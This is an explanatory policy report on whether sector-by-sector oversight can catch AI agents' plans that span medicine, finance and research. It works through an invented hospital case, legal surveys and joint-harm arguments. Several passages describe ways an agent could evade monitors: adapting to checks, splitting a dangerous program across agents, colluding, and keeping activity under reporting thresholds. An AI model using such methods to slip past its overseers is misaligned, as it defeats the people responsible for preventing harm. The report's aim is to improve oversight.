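# Can sector-by-sector oversight detect AI plans that span several domains?

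## What could go wrong when AI is overseen one sector at a time?

Governments and professions mostly oversee risky work one domain at a time, where a domain is an area of activity with its own rules and experts. Hospital committees and medicines regulators look at treatment, financial regulators look at trades, and ethics boards and funders look at research. Under this sector-by-sector oversight, each regulator or reviewer checks only the activity in their own domain. The arrangement suits human specialists, who rarely work across domains as different as medicine and commodity trading. But some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the work of all these specialists. One of these systems could carry out a cross-domain plan, meaning a set of actions in two or more domains that together serve one goal. Each reviewer might find their own part of the plan harmless while the whole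 plan caused serious damage, even if nobody intended it.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers Brazil, India, Kenya and the UK among others, found that about a quarter of the instruments it collected were sectoral, meaning rules for finance, health, elections or online safety that include provisions on AI. These all came from ten of the jurisdictions, and the other ten relied on general AI rules alone. According to the survey, a sector regulator can reach a company through their existing relationship, but only as far as that relationship extends. For example, a bank supervisor can question a bank about its AI's trades, but has no obvious standing to ask about the same AI's work for a clinic.

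### Agents, logs and monitors

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as using software, sending messages or making payments. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of arranging an overseas holiday. The agent would research destinations, weigh them against the traveller's tastes and budget, plan an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange a visa. It combines a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, with software for planning, memory and tool use. Planning means breaking a large task into small ones, and tool use means calling outside software, for instance to query a search engine or make a payment with the user's credentials.

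The person who gives an agent its task may know little about how the agent will do it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The agent then chooses how to reach the user's goal, can change its approach as new information comes in, and can recruit other AI systems as assistants.

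An agent has a developer, which builds the AI model, and a deployer, which puts it to use in a product or organisation. One company can be both, but often more parties are involved. Reed and colleagues, who count the user as a separate party, say that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own use but may never hear about weaknesses that others have already found. In their account, no single party has a complete picture of how the system works.

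An action log is a record of what an AI agent did, when, with which tool and for whom. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes on a task. A problem can be visible in the trajectory but not in any single step, as a small experiment by the AI company Anthropic shows. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe the results in *Regulating AI Agents*. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it also kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no single bad output was the problem. A reviewer who saw only one discounted sale would have had little to object to.

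A monitor is a person, a team or another program that examines such records. A cross-domain monitor examines an AI's actions in several domains together.

### The hospital group, an invented example

Suppose a large hospital group uses one AI agent to keep treatment protocols up to date, manage purchasing and spare cash, and help plan research.

Over a year the agent revises the protocols so that more patients depend on one medicine. The clinical committee approves the changes because the trial results are good and the drug is at least as safe as the alternatives. The agent also signs long supply contracts for the medicine and takes financial positions that pay if its price rises. The finance office sees contracts that secure a heavily used medicine and positions that look like a hedge, a trade that offsets a cost the group would otherwise bear. An outside financial regulator, if one looked,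 would see modest trades with an ordinary purpose. The agent also steers the group's research away from substitutes. The research board sees worthy projects at the top of a ranked list, and a replacement for a medicine that works well is easy to rank low.

Then the medicine runs short because the new protocols have raised demand, the contracts have tied up stock that other hospitals would have bought, and no substitute is ready. The price rises and the positions make a profit. Patients elsewhere go without the medicine first, and the group's own patients do too once deliveries fall behind.

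No reviewer made an obvious mistake with the documents they had. But the finance office would have interpreted the hedge differently if it had known that the same agent was driving up demand, and the clinical committee might have hesitated over the protocol if it had known that work on the alternatives was ending.

The example makes two assumptions that favor the worry. It assumes the hospital group buys enough of a medicine to move its price, which few groups do, so the group has to be very large or the medicine has to have few makers. It also assumes that the offices don't share information. In a real hospital group, the chief pharmacist might well attend both the clinical and the purchasing meetings, and a board oversees every office. Informal links like these probably stop many bad combinations, but they depend on people having time to notice.

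### How such a plan could come about

A person might direct the plan in pieces. A finance director who wants trading profits asks the agent to review the protocols in January, lock in supply in March and reconsider the research budget in May, without ever mentioning the purpose. The agent is only following instructions. The director could also give each task to a different agent, and then no single agent's trajectory would contain the plan.

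Alternatively, the AI itself might pursue a harmful goal. The agent seeks trading gains whatever happens to patients, and it chooses steps that serve that goal, including ones that reviewers are likely to approve. Reed and colleagues cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, may encourage agents to find ways around monitoring and guardrails. Such an agent would be hard for anyone to oversee because it would adapt to the checks it faced.

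The remaining possibility is that nobody intended the shortage. The hospital group tells its agent to lower the cost of care and protect the budget from price swings, which are both ordinary goals. Moving many patients to one effective medicine lowers costs, contracts and hedges protect the budget, and research into substitutes for a drug that already works looks like waste. The shortage is then a side effect that nobody checked for. Kolt discusses a similarly incomplete instruction, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but doesn't say which methods are off limits.

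Kolt also contrasts human and AI agents. When human agents cause harm, the problem is often motive, as with a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. With AI agents, the problem is often competence, as with a customer-service agent that gives wrong answers in an unfamiliar situation. The vending machine case is a failure of competence. The hospital agent with the ordinary goal fits neither description, since it is loyal to its employer and fairly good at its job. This case is difficult for oversight because investigators looking for bad intent would find none in the instructions or the agent.

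*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that harmful behaviour can arise in a network of agents even when each agent looks benign, and that agents can collude without being instructed to. It comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the four British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications.

### What the overseer may be missing

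Reed and colleagues hold that oversight is meaningful only where reviewers have "visibility, expertise, authority, and practical capacity to act". For cross-domain plans, it is useful to ask whether the overseer has the data, the expertise to interpret it, the legal authority to act on it, and enough time to act before the harm occurs.

The clinical committee in the example lacks data because nobody sends it trading records. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach everyone involved in an AI system. Firms keep it confidential, or the firm that created the risk may not know of it. The risk may also come from the way separate parts interact and appear only once the system is in use, which is closest to the hospital group's situation. Reed and colleagues add that firms have some incentive to monitor less closely, because thorough monitoring produces evidence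 that a regulator can later use against them. If a firm did monitor less closely, the missing data may never have been collected.

Even if the committee gets the trading records, it may have nobody who can tell a hedge from a bet. Kolt traces this difficulty to delegation itself, since people often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work, and then lack the skill to check it. Public bodies have the same problem on a larger scale. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and economists, spread over six units. Gardhouse and colleagues compare it with METR, which tests advanced AI models and employs 30 people on a much narrower set of questions.

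An overseer who understands a whole plan may still lack the legal power to stop it. The EU AI Act attaches its duties to individual AI systems and their providers, the Act's word for developers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when an agent chains together several providers' systems through tools the deployer picked, the chain itself has no provider in the Act's sense. The Act also doesn't require a conformity assessment, its check against the legal requirements, for the combination. In the United States, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that federal AI documents give thin coverage to most socioeconomic risks, which cut across many sectors, and neglect some exposed industries. Finance and insurance rated as extremely vulnerable in 17 of 24 categories of risk, yet under 30% of the documents on any broad type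 of risk mentioned the sector. Counting mentions is a crude way to measure legal power, since ordinary financial law applies to a trade whether or not it names AI. The thin coverage of risks that cross sectors is stronger evidence of a gap in oversight.

An overseer may also lack time. DRCF notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes it hard for the user to follow. The usual emergency tools have limits too. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone specified those events in advance, and a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. A rollback can't restore treatment that a patient has already missed. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the EU AI Act relies on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market and update periodically after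 that. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists how often to monitor among its open questions. In the hospital group, a yearly review might well uncover the protocols, the trades and the abandoned research, but only after the pharmacies were empty, too late to do more than assign blame.

These gaps need different fixes. A pooled record, meaning action logs from several domains or organisations that a monitor can search together, would supply data. It would not give a clinician the expertise to understand a derivatives contract, or give anyone the authority to cancel one.

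### What general-purpose AI changes

Large organisations have always been able to harm people through a combination of decisions that each looked sensible. A hospital group with an entirely human staff could cause the same shortage. To do it on purpose, though, someone would have to win over or deceive a senior doctor, a trader and a research manager, any of whom might ask an awkward question or go to a regulator. The need for many specialists is a safeguard, and it is lost when one AI agent does all three jobs and has no colleagues to persuade. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe something similar for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which have traditionally required expertise, restricted materials and coordination across domains. They write that general-purpose AI could lower the barriers of knowledge,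 although an attacker would still face the physical ones.

Their main distinction, between task-specific and general-purpose systems, explains why older methods of checking AI help so little with this. A task-specific system does one job, such as scoring loan applicants, so its developer and deployer both know what it is for, can test it against known answers, and can foresee most of the ways it might hurt someone. A general-purpose model can screen job candidates, draft legal documents, write code or make up children's stories, and its developer cannot foresee many of its eventual uses. The hospital group's overseers would therefore learn almost nothing from a pre-release test about a danger that exists only in one combination of uses at one deployer.

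Kolt argues that monitoring a highly capable agent is expensive, particularly when it works faster than any human and in many places at once. He quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Slowing the agent until reviewers can keep up would remove much of the reason for using it.

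Wang and colleagues nonetheless partly favour sector-by-sector oversight. Separate frameworks already govern medicine, lending and other sectors, whereas rules for general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow. They therefore think regulators should mostly target uses and consequences. This seems right for harm that lies within one use, since a dangerous treatment protocol is a medical matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. It works less well for the hospital group, where three acceptable uses add up to an unacceptable result. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to examine the entire "risk chain" behind a use, including barriers outside the AI system. That comes closer to covering the hospital group's case, but the examination still starts from a single use.

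The hospital group's agent has more freedom than most agents had in March 2026, when the British regulators in DRCF assessed them. DRCF classed most practical deployments as assistants, or as operators that handle a bounded job such as an expense claim. It called semi-independent systems, which start and coordinate work by themselves, mostly theoretical. That may already be out of date, since by July Reed and colleagues could cite a newspaper report of an OpenAI agent that had hacked another company's platform by itself. But even an AI with little independence can cross domains. DRCF's example is a retail assistant, which could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and competition law, and so concern all four regulators at once.

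## Who oversees AI systems today, and what does each overseer see?

The hospital group's agent would have more overseers than the retail assistant that DRCF described. Some are public authorities, and others are committees or staff within the group. Each starts a review in response to a particular event, such as an application or a complaint, and hears little about work that doesn't lead to one. Details vary by country, but the usual division is as follows.

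| Overseer | What starts a review | What they examine | What never reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | A company applies to sell a drug, or someone reports a side effect | The drug's safety, quality and effectiveness | Hospital protocols, supply contracts, trades |
| Device regulator | A company offers software for diagnosis or treatment, or someone reports an injury | The software's medical purpose and the evidence for it | The same software's work in purchasing and finance |
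| Financial supervisor | A firm seeks authorisation, a regular report falls due, or a broker reports a suspicious trade | Financial firms and market conduct | Treatment protocols and research budgets |
| Research ethics committee | A researcher proposes a study involving people | Consent and the risks to participants | Studies that nobody proposes |
| Biosafety committee | A researcher plans work with dangerous organisms or modified genes | Containment and staff safety | Anything outside the laboratory |
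| Data-protection authority | Someone complains, or an organisation reports a breach | The use of personal data | Contracts and trades that contain no personal data |
| Internal compliance team | An audit falls due, or staff report a problem | Whatever managers assign to the team | Work that the team believes others are checking |

Medicines regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug and for which conditions. Hospitals and doctors then decide who gets it, so a protocol that moves thousands of patients to an approved drug needs no permission from the regulator. Regulators watch for shortages mainly on the supply side. In the United States, makers of many important medicines must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they expect production to be interrupted, but a hospital group that contracts for an unusually large share of the stock does not have to tell the FDA.

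The financial supervisor also has little direct contact with a hospital group. Reed and colleagues explain that British firms need authorisation before they provide financial services. A hospital group that trades only for itself normally provides none, so the supervisor deals mostly with the group's bank or broker. Rules against market manipulation still apply to the group, but a broker has little reason to report a modest position that looks like a hedge.

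An ethics committee would not see the abandoned research on substitutes, because it reviews only the studies that researchers bring to it. Under American federal rules on research with human participants, committees weighing a study's risks also should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings, such as effects on public policy.

The data-protection authority is the outside body most likely to connect the clinic with the trading desk, because it oversees every department that holds personal data. If the agent used patient records to forecast demand for the medicine and then traded on the forecast, the authority could ask whether the group had collected the records for that purpose. But the agent could make much the same forecast from anonymous totals, and then the authority would probably have no case.

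The group's own compliance staff could, in principle, see everything. Hodge (2024), in *AI and regulatory overlap*, reports a common failure in which the legal, technology and risk teams are so afraid of duplicating work that each assumes another team is reviewing a particular use of AI, and nobody is. The lawyers he interviewed suggest giving one person the authority to make decisions about AI risk, or setting up a team from several departments. Their account comes from professional experience, and Hodge doesn't say how many companies have the problem. Reed and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from online platforms, where a review by the British communications regulator, Ofcom, found that many providers failed to identify clearly who was responsible for their risk assessments.

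Several regulators may also examine the same system without combining their findings. Hodge imagines a British bank that uses AI to score loan applicants and tailor its marketing. If the AI went wrong, the bank could face separate questions about discrimination, consent to the use of data, mis-selling, misleading advertising and pricing. Reed and colleagues say that such legal frameworks raise incompatible questions about the same system.

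### Three legal designs

The UK has no general AI statute and relies mainly on existing regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists sixteen British instruments relevant to general-purpose AI, of which only two are binding law, each covering a single sector. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it has no statutory mandate and examines only the models that companies choose to submit.

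Reed and colleagues describe an Ofcom investigation in early 2026 that shows how narrow a British regulator's remit can be. Ofcom could examine whether the platform X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but it could not investigate how the standalone service of Grok, an AI chatbot, created such images.

In the United States, the hospital group would deal with the FDA over medicines and devices, and with the securities and commodities regulators over its trades. The federal health department would oversee patient privacy and much of the group's research, and state authorities would license its hospitals and doctors. States also have their own AI laws. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, imposes duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Colorado's 2024 law set requirements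 for developers of high-risk systems in many domains.

Some state bills are worded in ways that don't suit general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that requires disclosure of who owns the datasets and which "factors in the data" are behind an AI's output. A company could list those factors for a program that scores loan applicants, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list.

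The EU AI Act applies in every sector, and its rules depend more on the class of AI than on the sector. Developers of high-risk systems must show that a system is safe before releasing it, either by meeting European standards or by submitting it for testing. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and they have further duties if a model poses systemic risk. Most other AI is largely outside the Act. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment but not purchasing or managing spare cash, so much of the hospital agent's work would probably fall outside the strictest rules.

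Those rules are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Once they apply, many authorities will share enforcement. National authorities will check most high-risk systems, financial regulators will supervise those in finance, and the EU AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models.

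The Act assesses systems one at a time, which suits agents poorly. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes an output is either right or wrong. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges the danger DRCF warned of, that agents that each look benign can cause harm when they interact. But according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the code gives no guidance on how to reduce that danger or on whether model developers are responsible for it.

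Small incidents are another weak point in the Californian and EU rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison that found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

### Supervising one firm at a time, after the event

Supervisors in all these places do much of their work after the fact, using information that the firm supplies. Reed and colleagues examined British financial regulation, data protection, the rules for online platforms and the EU AI Act, and argue that this method works poorly for autonomous AI. A supervisor has to judge in advance whether a firm has guarded against what its AI might do, which is hard when the AI's behaviour is unpredictable. After a failure, the supervisor has to find the cause, but the AI may not behave the same way again, and its explanation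 of its reasoning can be plausible but false.

Supervisors also try to learn from failures so they can warn other firms. Reed and colleagues think this becomes harder too, because one breach by an agent is poor evidence of whether that service, or a similar one, will repeat it.

Some dangers don't show up in any one firm. Agents built on similar models and overlapping data may settle on the same strategy without any contact between the firms that use them, and in a financial market they could all trade in the same direction at once. The same could happen with medicines, which weakens the assumption in the invented hospital group example that one group must be large enough to move the price alone. If twenty medium-sized groups used agents built on one model, and every agent favoured the same drug, their combined purchases could move the price, but an inspector who visited any one group would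 find a sensible purchasing policy.

The supply chain makes this worse because no company in it has all the information. Reed and colleagues add that a failure can result from several companies' choices, each reasonable on its own. Regulation still places most of the responsibility on the company that uses the AI. That company is easy to identify and fine, but it can't give a supervisor information that its suppliers never shared.

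One way regulators can reach suppliers is through contracts, as the British Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does when financial firms outsource their computing. The firm has to make sure that the supplier discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, whose actions the suppliers can't predict.

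The other way is to regulate the supplier directly. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expect it to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. The regulators would then receive reports from both the banks and their AI suppliers, but would still have to combine them, which takes expertise the regulators may not have. The regime exists to protect the financial system, so a medicine shortage would be outside its purpose even if the same AI model were involved.

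This is a legal argument and doesn't measure how often supervisors miss something. Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded the research. The main proposal, to bring AI suppliers under the regulations that cover their customers, would add to Microsoft's duties, so it doesn't appear to favour the sponsor. The suggestion that only large AI providers may have the expertise to analyse risks across a whole system deserves more caution.

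### Two surveys of the written rules

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* compares 684 federal AI documents, from January 2020 to January 2026, with the judgments of 272 experts. A language model scored how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk, from no mention to a detailed description of safeguards. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 in a three-round survey in late 2025.

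To compare the two, the researchers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which is a rating of 5 and converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents on these harms mention finance, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The researchers then combined each sector's 24 gaps using a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large gaps.

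Finance had the largest gap on this measure. When the researchers also accounted for the documents' level of detail, finance and health care had the worst coverage relative to their vulnerability. The hospital group's agent works mainly in those two sectors. Only nine of the 684 documents mentioned risks from interactions among several AI agents, and only one discussed them in any detail.

The scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap in regulation. The method makes most gaps positive, because experts rated nearly every sector at least moderately vulnerable and no sector is likely to appear in every document. A bill that never passed counts as much as an enacted law. The scoring is also uncertain, because the wider project compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before choosing a model to score the rest.

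For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, five researchers collected 101 instruments containing 382 relevant provisions in June and July 2026, and identified 144 bodies with a role in carrying them out. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, tests of AI models, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches of them, and duties to report serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. The study excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

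22% of the provisions were in binding law. About four in five of the bodies existed before they took on a role in AI. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those four had only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

The findings on incident reporting are the most relevant to cross-domain plans. Every reporting duty the researchers found requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None requires anyone to combine reports from different organisations, and no instrument creates a body to maintain the combined information. In the closest case to an exception, a supervisor is expected to understand all the AI its licensed firms use, but this arrangement covers one sector and relies on voluntary reports.

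Eight of the 27 reporting provisions also use channels set up under older regimes, such as those for cyber incidents and financial crime. These channels usually keep their original reporting triggers, so even a serious AI incident may not have to be reported to anyone if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. The hospital group's shortage could easily be such a case, since no data leaked, no computer failed and the trades looked like hedges.

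Both surveys cover written rules, so they can't show what supervisors do in practice. A financial regulator may consult the data-protection authority without being required to, and another regulator may leave mandatory reports unread. The American collection mostly excludes the general medical and financial law that also applies to AI. The twenty-jurisdiction survey records each body's legal powers but not its staff or budget. Companies may also treat non-binding guidance as mandatory. The survey lists no binding law for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The surveys are therefore good evidence that written AI rules rarely call for a combined view, but much weaker evidence of what overseers notice.

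### The case for sector regulators

Sector regulators know what harm looks like in their own field. Wang and colleagues explain that rules for general-purpose models are shallow because they have to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous. These rules rely mostly on technical measures, such as the size of the model or the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to whether it will do harm in a clinic or a bank.

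A sector regulator's existing relationship with a firm can also give force to documents that are not formally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found five financial-sector instruments on general-purpose AI, none of which created a statutory duty. It still classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable in practice, because a firm that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect questions at the next supervisory meeting. Such guidance can also take effect without waiting for legislation.

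Perhaps the strongest point in favour of these regulators is that some can act on a bad outcome whatever caused it. Data-protection law and British financial regulation require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and at least in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data-protection authority rejected that defence. A regulator with this power doesn't have to prove that an AI had a plan or work out how it reached its decisions.

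Reed and colleagues note that regulators publish guidance and tend to treat firms that follow it more leniently, so in practice an outcome-based rule requires something closer to due diligence than to a guaranteed outcome. Such a rule also helps only if it covers the relevant harm. The hospital group might have met every standard for its own patients, data and trades while other hospitals ran out of the medicine, because none of those standards required it to leave enough for others.

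Regulators can alert one another to bad conduct, but only after someone recognises it as bad. A competition lawyer told Hodge that once one British regulator learns of bad conduct, others are likely to find out and consider their own powers. In the hospital group, however, every reviewer had approved their part.

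## How can every part of a plan pass review while the whole is dangerous?

The hospital group's reviewers could all have done their jobs well and still approved the plan. Suppose a plan has parts x₁, …, xₖ, one in each of k domains. Overseer i sees only xᵢ and approves or refuses it by their own test. The plan goes ahead if every overseer approves, but whether it does harm depends on all the parts together, (x₁, …, xₖ).

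In effect, each overseer keeps a list of acceptable parts, and any combination of parts from these lists will pass, even one that nobody has considered. An overseer can remove a part that is harmful in every combination. But if no single part xᵢ determines the harm, every part of a harmful plan may also appear in harmless plans, and separate tests may not catch the harmful one. The overseers could stop it by rejecting more parts, but they would then also reject harmless plans that contain those parts.

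Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a minimal version of this joint-harm argument. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden result requires both, so each agent is safe alone but the pair is not. Spera calls the proof intentionally simple. He also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded AI tasks contained a step that needed two or more earlier ones, much as booking a flight may need both a price and a visa check. That figure measures how common joint requirements are in ordinary work, not how often they are dangerous. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on a related checking method.

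Certifying each agent separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows this with agents that work like keys and locks. A "key" agent sends a number and stops. A "lock" agent runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Key 1 is safe with lock 2, and key 2 is safe with lock 1, so a list of approved agents must include all four to allow every safe pair. But it would then also allow key 1 with lock 1, which is dangerous.

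Franco and Gershenson also describe a dangerous program split between two agents. One agent transforms the data, and the other reverses the transformation and completes the task. Neither piece is the dangerous program, so even a perfect monitor on each agent would let its piece through. A monitor that read both agents' records would cover both pieces, though the agents may belong to different organisations. It would still have to work out what the combined program does. No general method can always do this, and it can take impractically long even for agents with limited memory. These are worst-case results about abstract programs, so they don't show that a pharmacist would struggle to recognise a coming shortage.

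### Two yes-or-no facts

In the most extreme case, each overseer's information is useless on its own but conclusive when combined with the others'. For example, the hospital group may or may not hold a financial position that pays if the medicine's price rises, and it may or may not still have to buy the medicine at the market price. Harm here means that a change in the price would leave the group with a large net gain or loss.

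| Holds the position? | Still has to buy at the market price? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The price doesn't matter |
| Yes | Yes | The position offsets the cost, so it is a real hedge |
| Yes | No | The position is a bet on the price |
| No | Yes | The group has no protection if the price rises |

Harm occurs when exactly one answer is "yes". Suppose each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and neither affects the other. The chance of harm is then 1/2. If the finance office learns that the group holds the position, harm now depends on whether the group still has to buy, so the chance is still 1/2. The chance also stays at 1/2 if the purchasing office learns only its own fact. Anyone who knows both facts knows for certain whether harm will occur.

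Information theorists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or". *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses it as the standard example of synergistic information, which is present in the whole but in none of the parts. Each fact alone provides zero bits of information about the harm, but together they provide one bit, enough to settle a question with even odds. More staff or better training in the finance office wouldn't help, because its records don't contain the answer. Privacy lawyers worry about a similar effect, in which harmless records reveal a secret when combined.

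Most dangerous plans are probably less well hidden than in the XOR case, because they need several ingredients at once. *Biological Information* (2020) discusses this case, known as AND, alongside XOR. Suppose two fair coins each determine a "yes" or "no", each overseer sees one answer, and harm occurs only if both are "yes". The chance of harm is initially 1/4. An overseer who sees a "yes" should raise it to 1/2, and one who sees a "no" can rule harm out. Either overseer could therefore prevent the harm by refusing every "yes", but half of those refusals would block something harmless. If harm were rare, nearly all the refusals would block something harmless.

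### The hospital group in odds

A more realistic calculation, using invented numbers, assumes that dangerous plans are rare and the evidence of danger is weak. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless plans for every dangerous one, so the prior odds of danger are 1 to 10,000. The clinical committee sees only the new protocols, the finance office only the financial position, and the research board only the abandoned research. Suppose each of these three signals appears in half of dangerous plans and a tenth of harmless ones, which makes it five times as likely if the plan is dangerous.

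Under Bayes' rule, each independent signal multiplies the odds by five. An overseer who sees one signal gets odds of 5 to 10,000, or a chance of about 0.05%. An overseer who sees all three multiplies the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and gets 125 to 10,000, or about 1.2%. These odds are 25 times higher than those from any one domain, but the plan is still probably innocent, by about 80 to 1.

A 1.2% chance might justify phoning the chief pharmacist, but not cancelling patients' treatment, and a monitor covering thousands of organisations would have many calls to make. A monitor that waited for all three signals would miss most dangerous plans, since only one in eight (½ × ½ × ½) shows all of them.

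The calculation assumes that the signals are independent within each group of plans: among harmless plans, one signal does not make the others more likely, and the same holds among dangerous plans. Real hospitals would often break this assumption. For example, an honest drive to cut costs could produce all three signals at once. Someone who sees the first signal should then expect the others, so they add less evidence. If all three signals reflect a single underlying fact, the second and third add nothing. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which two identical signals together carry only one bit.

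Correlation can also strengthen the evidence. Suppose dangerous plans show either all three signals or none, because they need all three steps, while in harmless plans the signals coincide only by chance. Half of dangerous plans then show all three signals, but only one in a thousand harmless plans does, so the full set is 500 times as likely to appear in a dangerous plan as in a harmless one.

| Evidence | How much likelier if the plan is dangerous | Chance that the plan is dangerous |
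|---|---|---|
| One signal | 5 times | 0.05% |
| Three signals that reflect one fact | 5 times | 0.05% |
| Three overlapping signals, where the second doubles the odds and the third adds half again | 15 times | 0.15% |
| Three independent signals | 125 times | 1.2% |
| Three signals that always occur together in dangerous plans and only by chance in harmless ones | 500 times | 4.8% |

The value of pooling therefore depends heavily on how often harmless organisations show the same combination. To learn that, a monitor needs records from many ordinary hospitals, or advice from someone who knows how they work, because the hospital group's records alone aren't enough.

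### Staying below every threshold

Many rules require a report only when an activity exceeds a fixed size. If five sectors each set a threshold of 100 units, an agent can do 99 units of the activity in each, or 495 in total, without triggering a report. With k sectors and a threshold of T in each, the unreported total can reach almost k × T. It grows if the agent repeats the activity in the next reporting period or divides it among subsidiaries. If reports cause delays and the agent is instructed to work quickly, it may learn to prefer smaller transactions without intending to evade anyone.

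The sectors could close this gap by lowering their thresholds. If a total of 300 units is dangerous, at least one of the five parts must be 60 or more, so a threshold of 60 in each sector would catch every dangerous total. But the overseers would receive a report about every activity of 60 units or more, and most of these would not be part of a larger total. If the overseers pooled their records, they could apply one threshold to the sum instead.

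Adding up the parts of a plan works only when they share a unit, such as money, computing power or kilograms of a chemical. The parts of the hospital group's plan don't, because nobody can add patients on a new protocol to the value of a trade and the number of abandoned studies. A monitor would need to understand how the parts combine. Spera's method assumes that someone has already written down the rules for combining them, but nobody had done so in the hospital group.

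### Where sector-by-sector oversight is enough

The joint-harm argument is weakest for a plan with a chokepoint, a step that every version of the plan must pass through and that one overseer can check. Junk email is an example. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports research showing that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled the payments for 95% of spam that sold products. Changing banks was expensive, so spammers rarely did it. Someone who wanted to disrupt the trade could therefore focus on payments without tracking the spammers' other activities. But Virus Bulletin cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam doesn't directly sell anything.

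The hospital group's plan might have a chokepoint too. A rule could require approval before any buyer ties up more than a fifth of the national supply of an essential medicine. The official enforcing it would not need trading records or research budgets, because such a purchase is risky whatever its purpose. Few honest buyers need that much, so the rule would rarely get in their way. A rule against hedging medicine prices would also disrupt this plan, but it would block many sensible trades, and the shortage could happen without the hedge.

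Chokepoints may be especially useful against very capable agents. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents searching for advances among many dead ends, with some agents much better than others at choosing what to try next. In a purely digital setting, a highly capable agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the 100 possible advances required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Both agents faced the same authorisation delays, but the delays took up a larger share of the capable agent's total time because it wasted little time elsewhere.

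The simulation treats authorisation only as a delay, and no reviewer refuses a request. It also counts a run as finished only when the agent has made every available gain, so an agent gets no credit for finding a way around the authorised steps. The result is therefore evidence that mandatory checks give overseers more time, which matters because they are often too slow, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer would recognise a dangerous request. Luuk adds that these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital domains and recommends building physical steps into systems.

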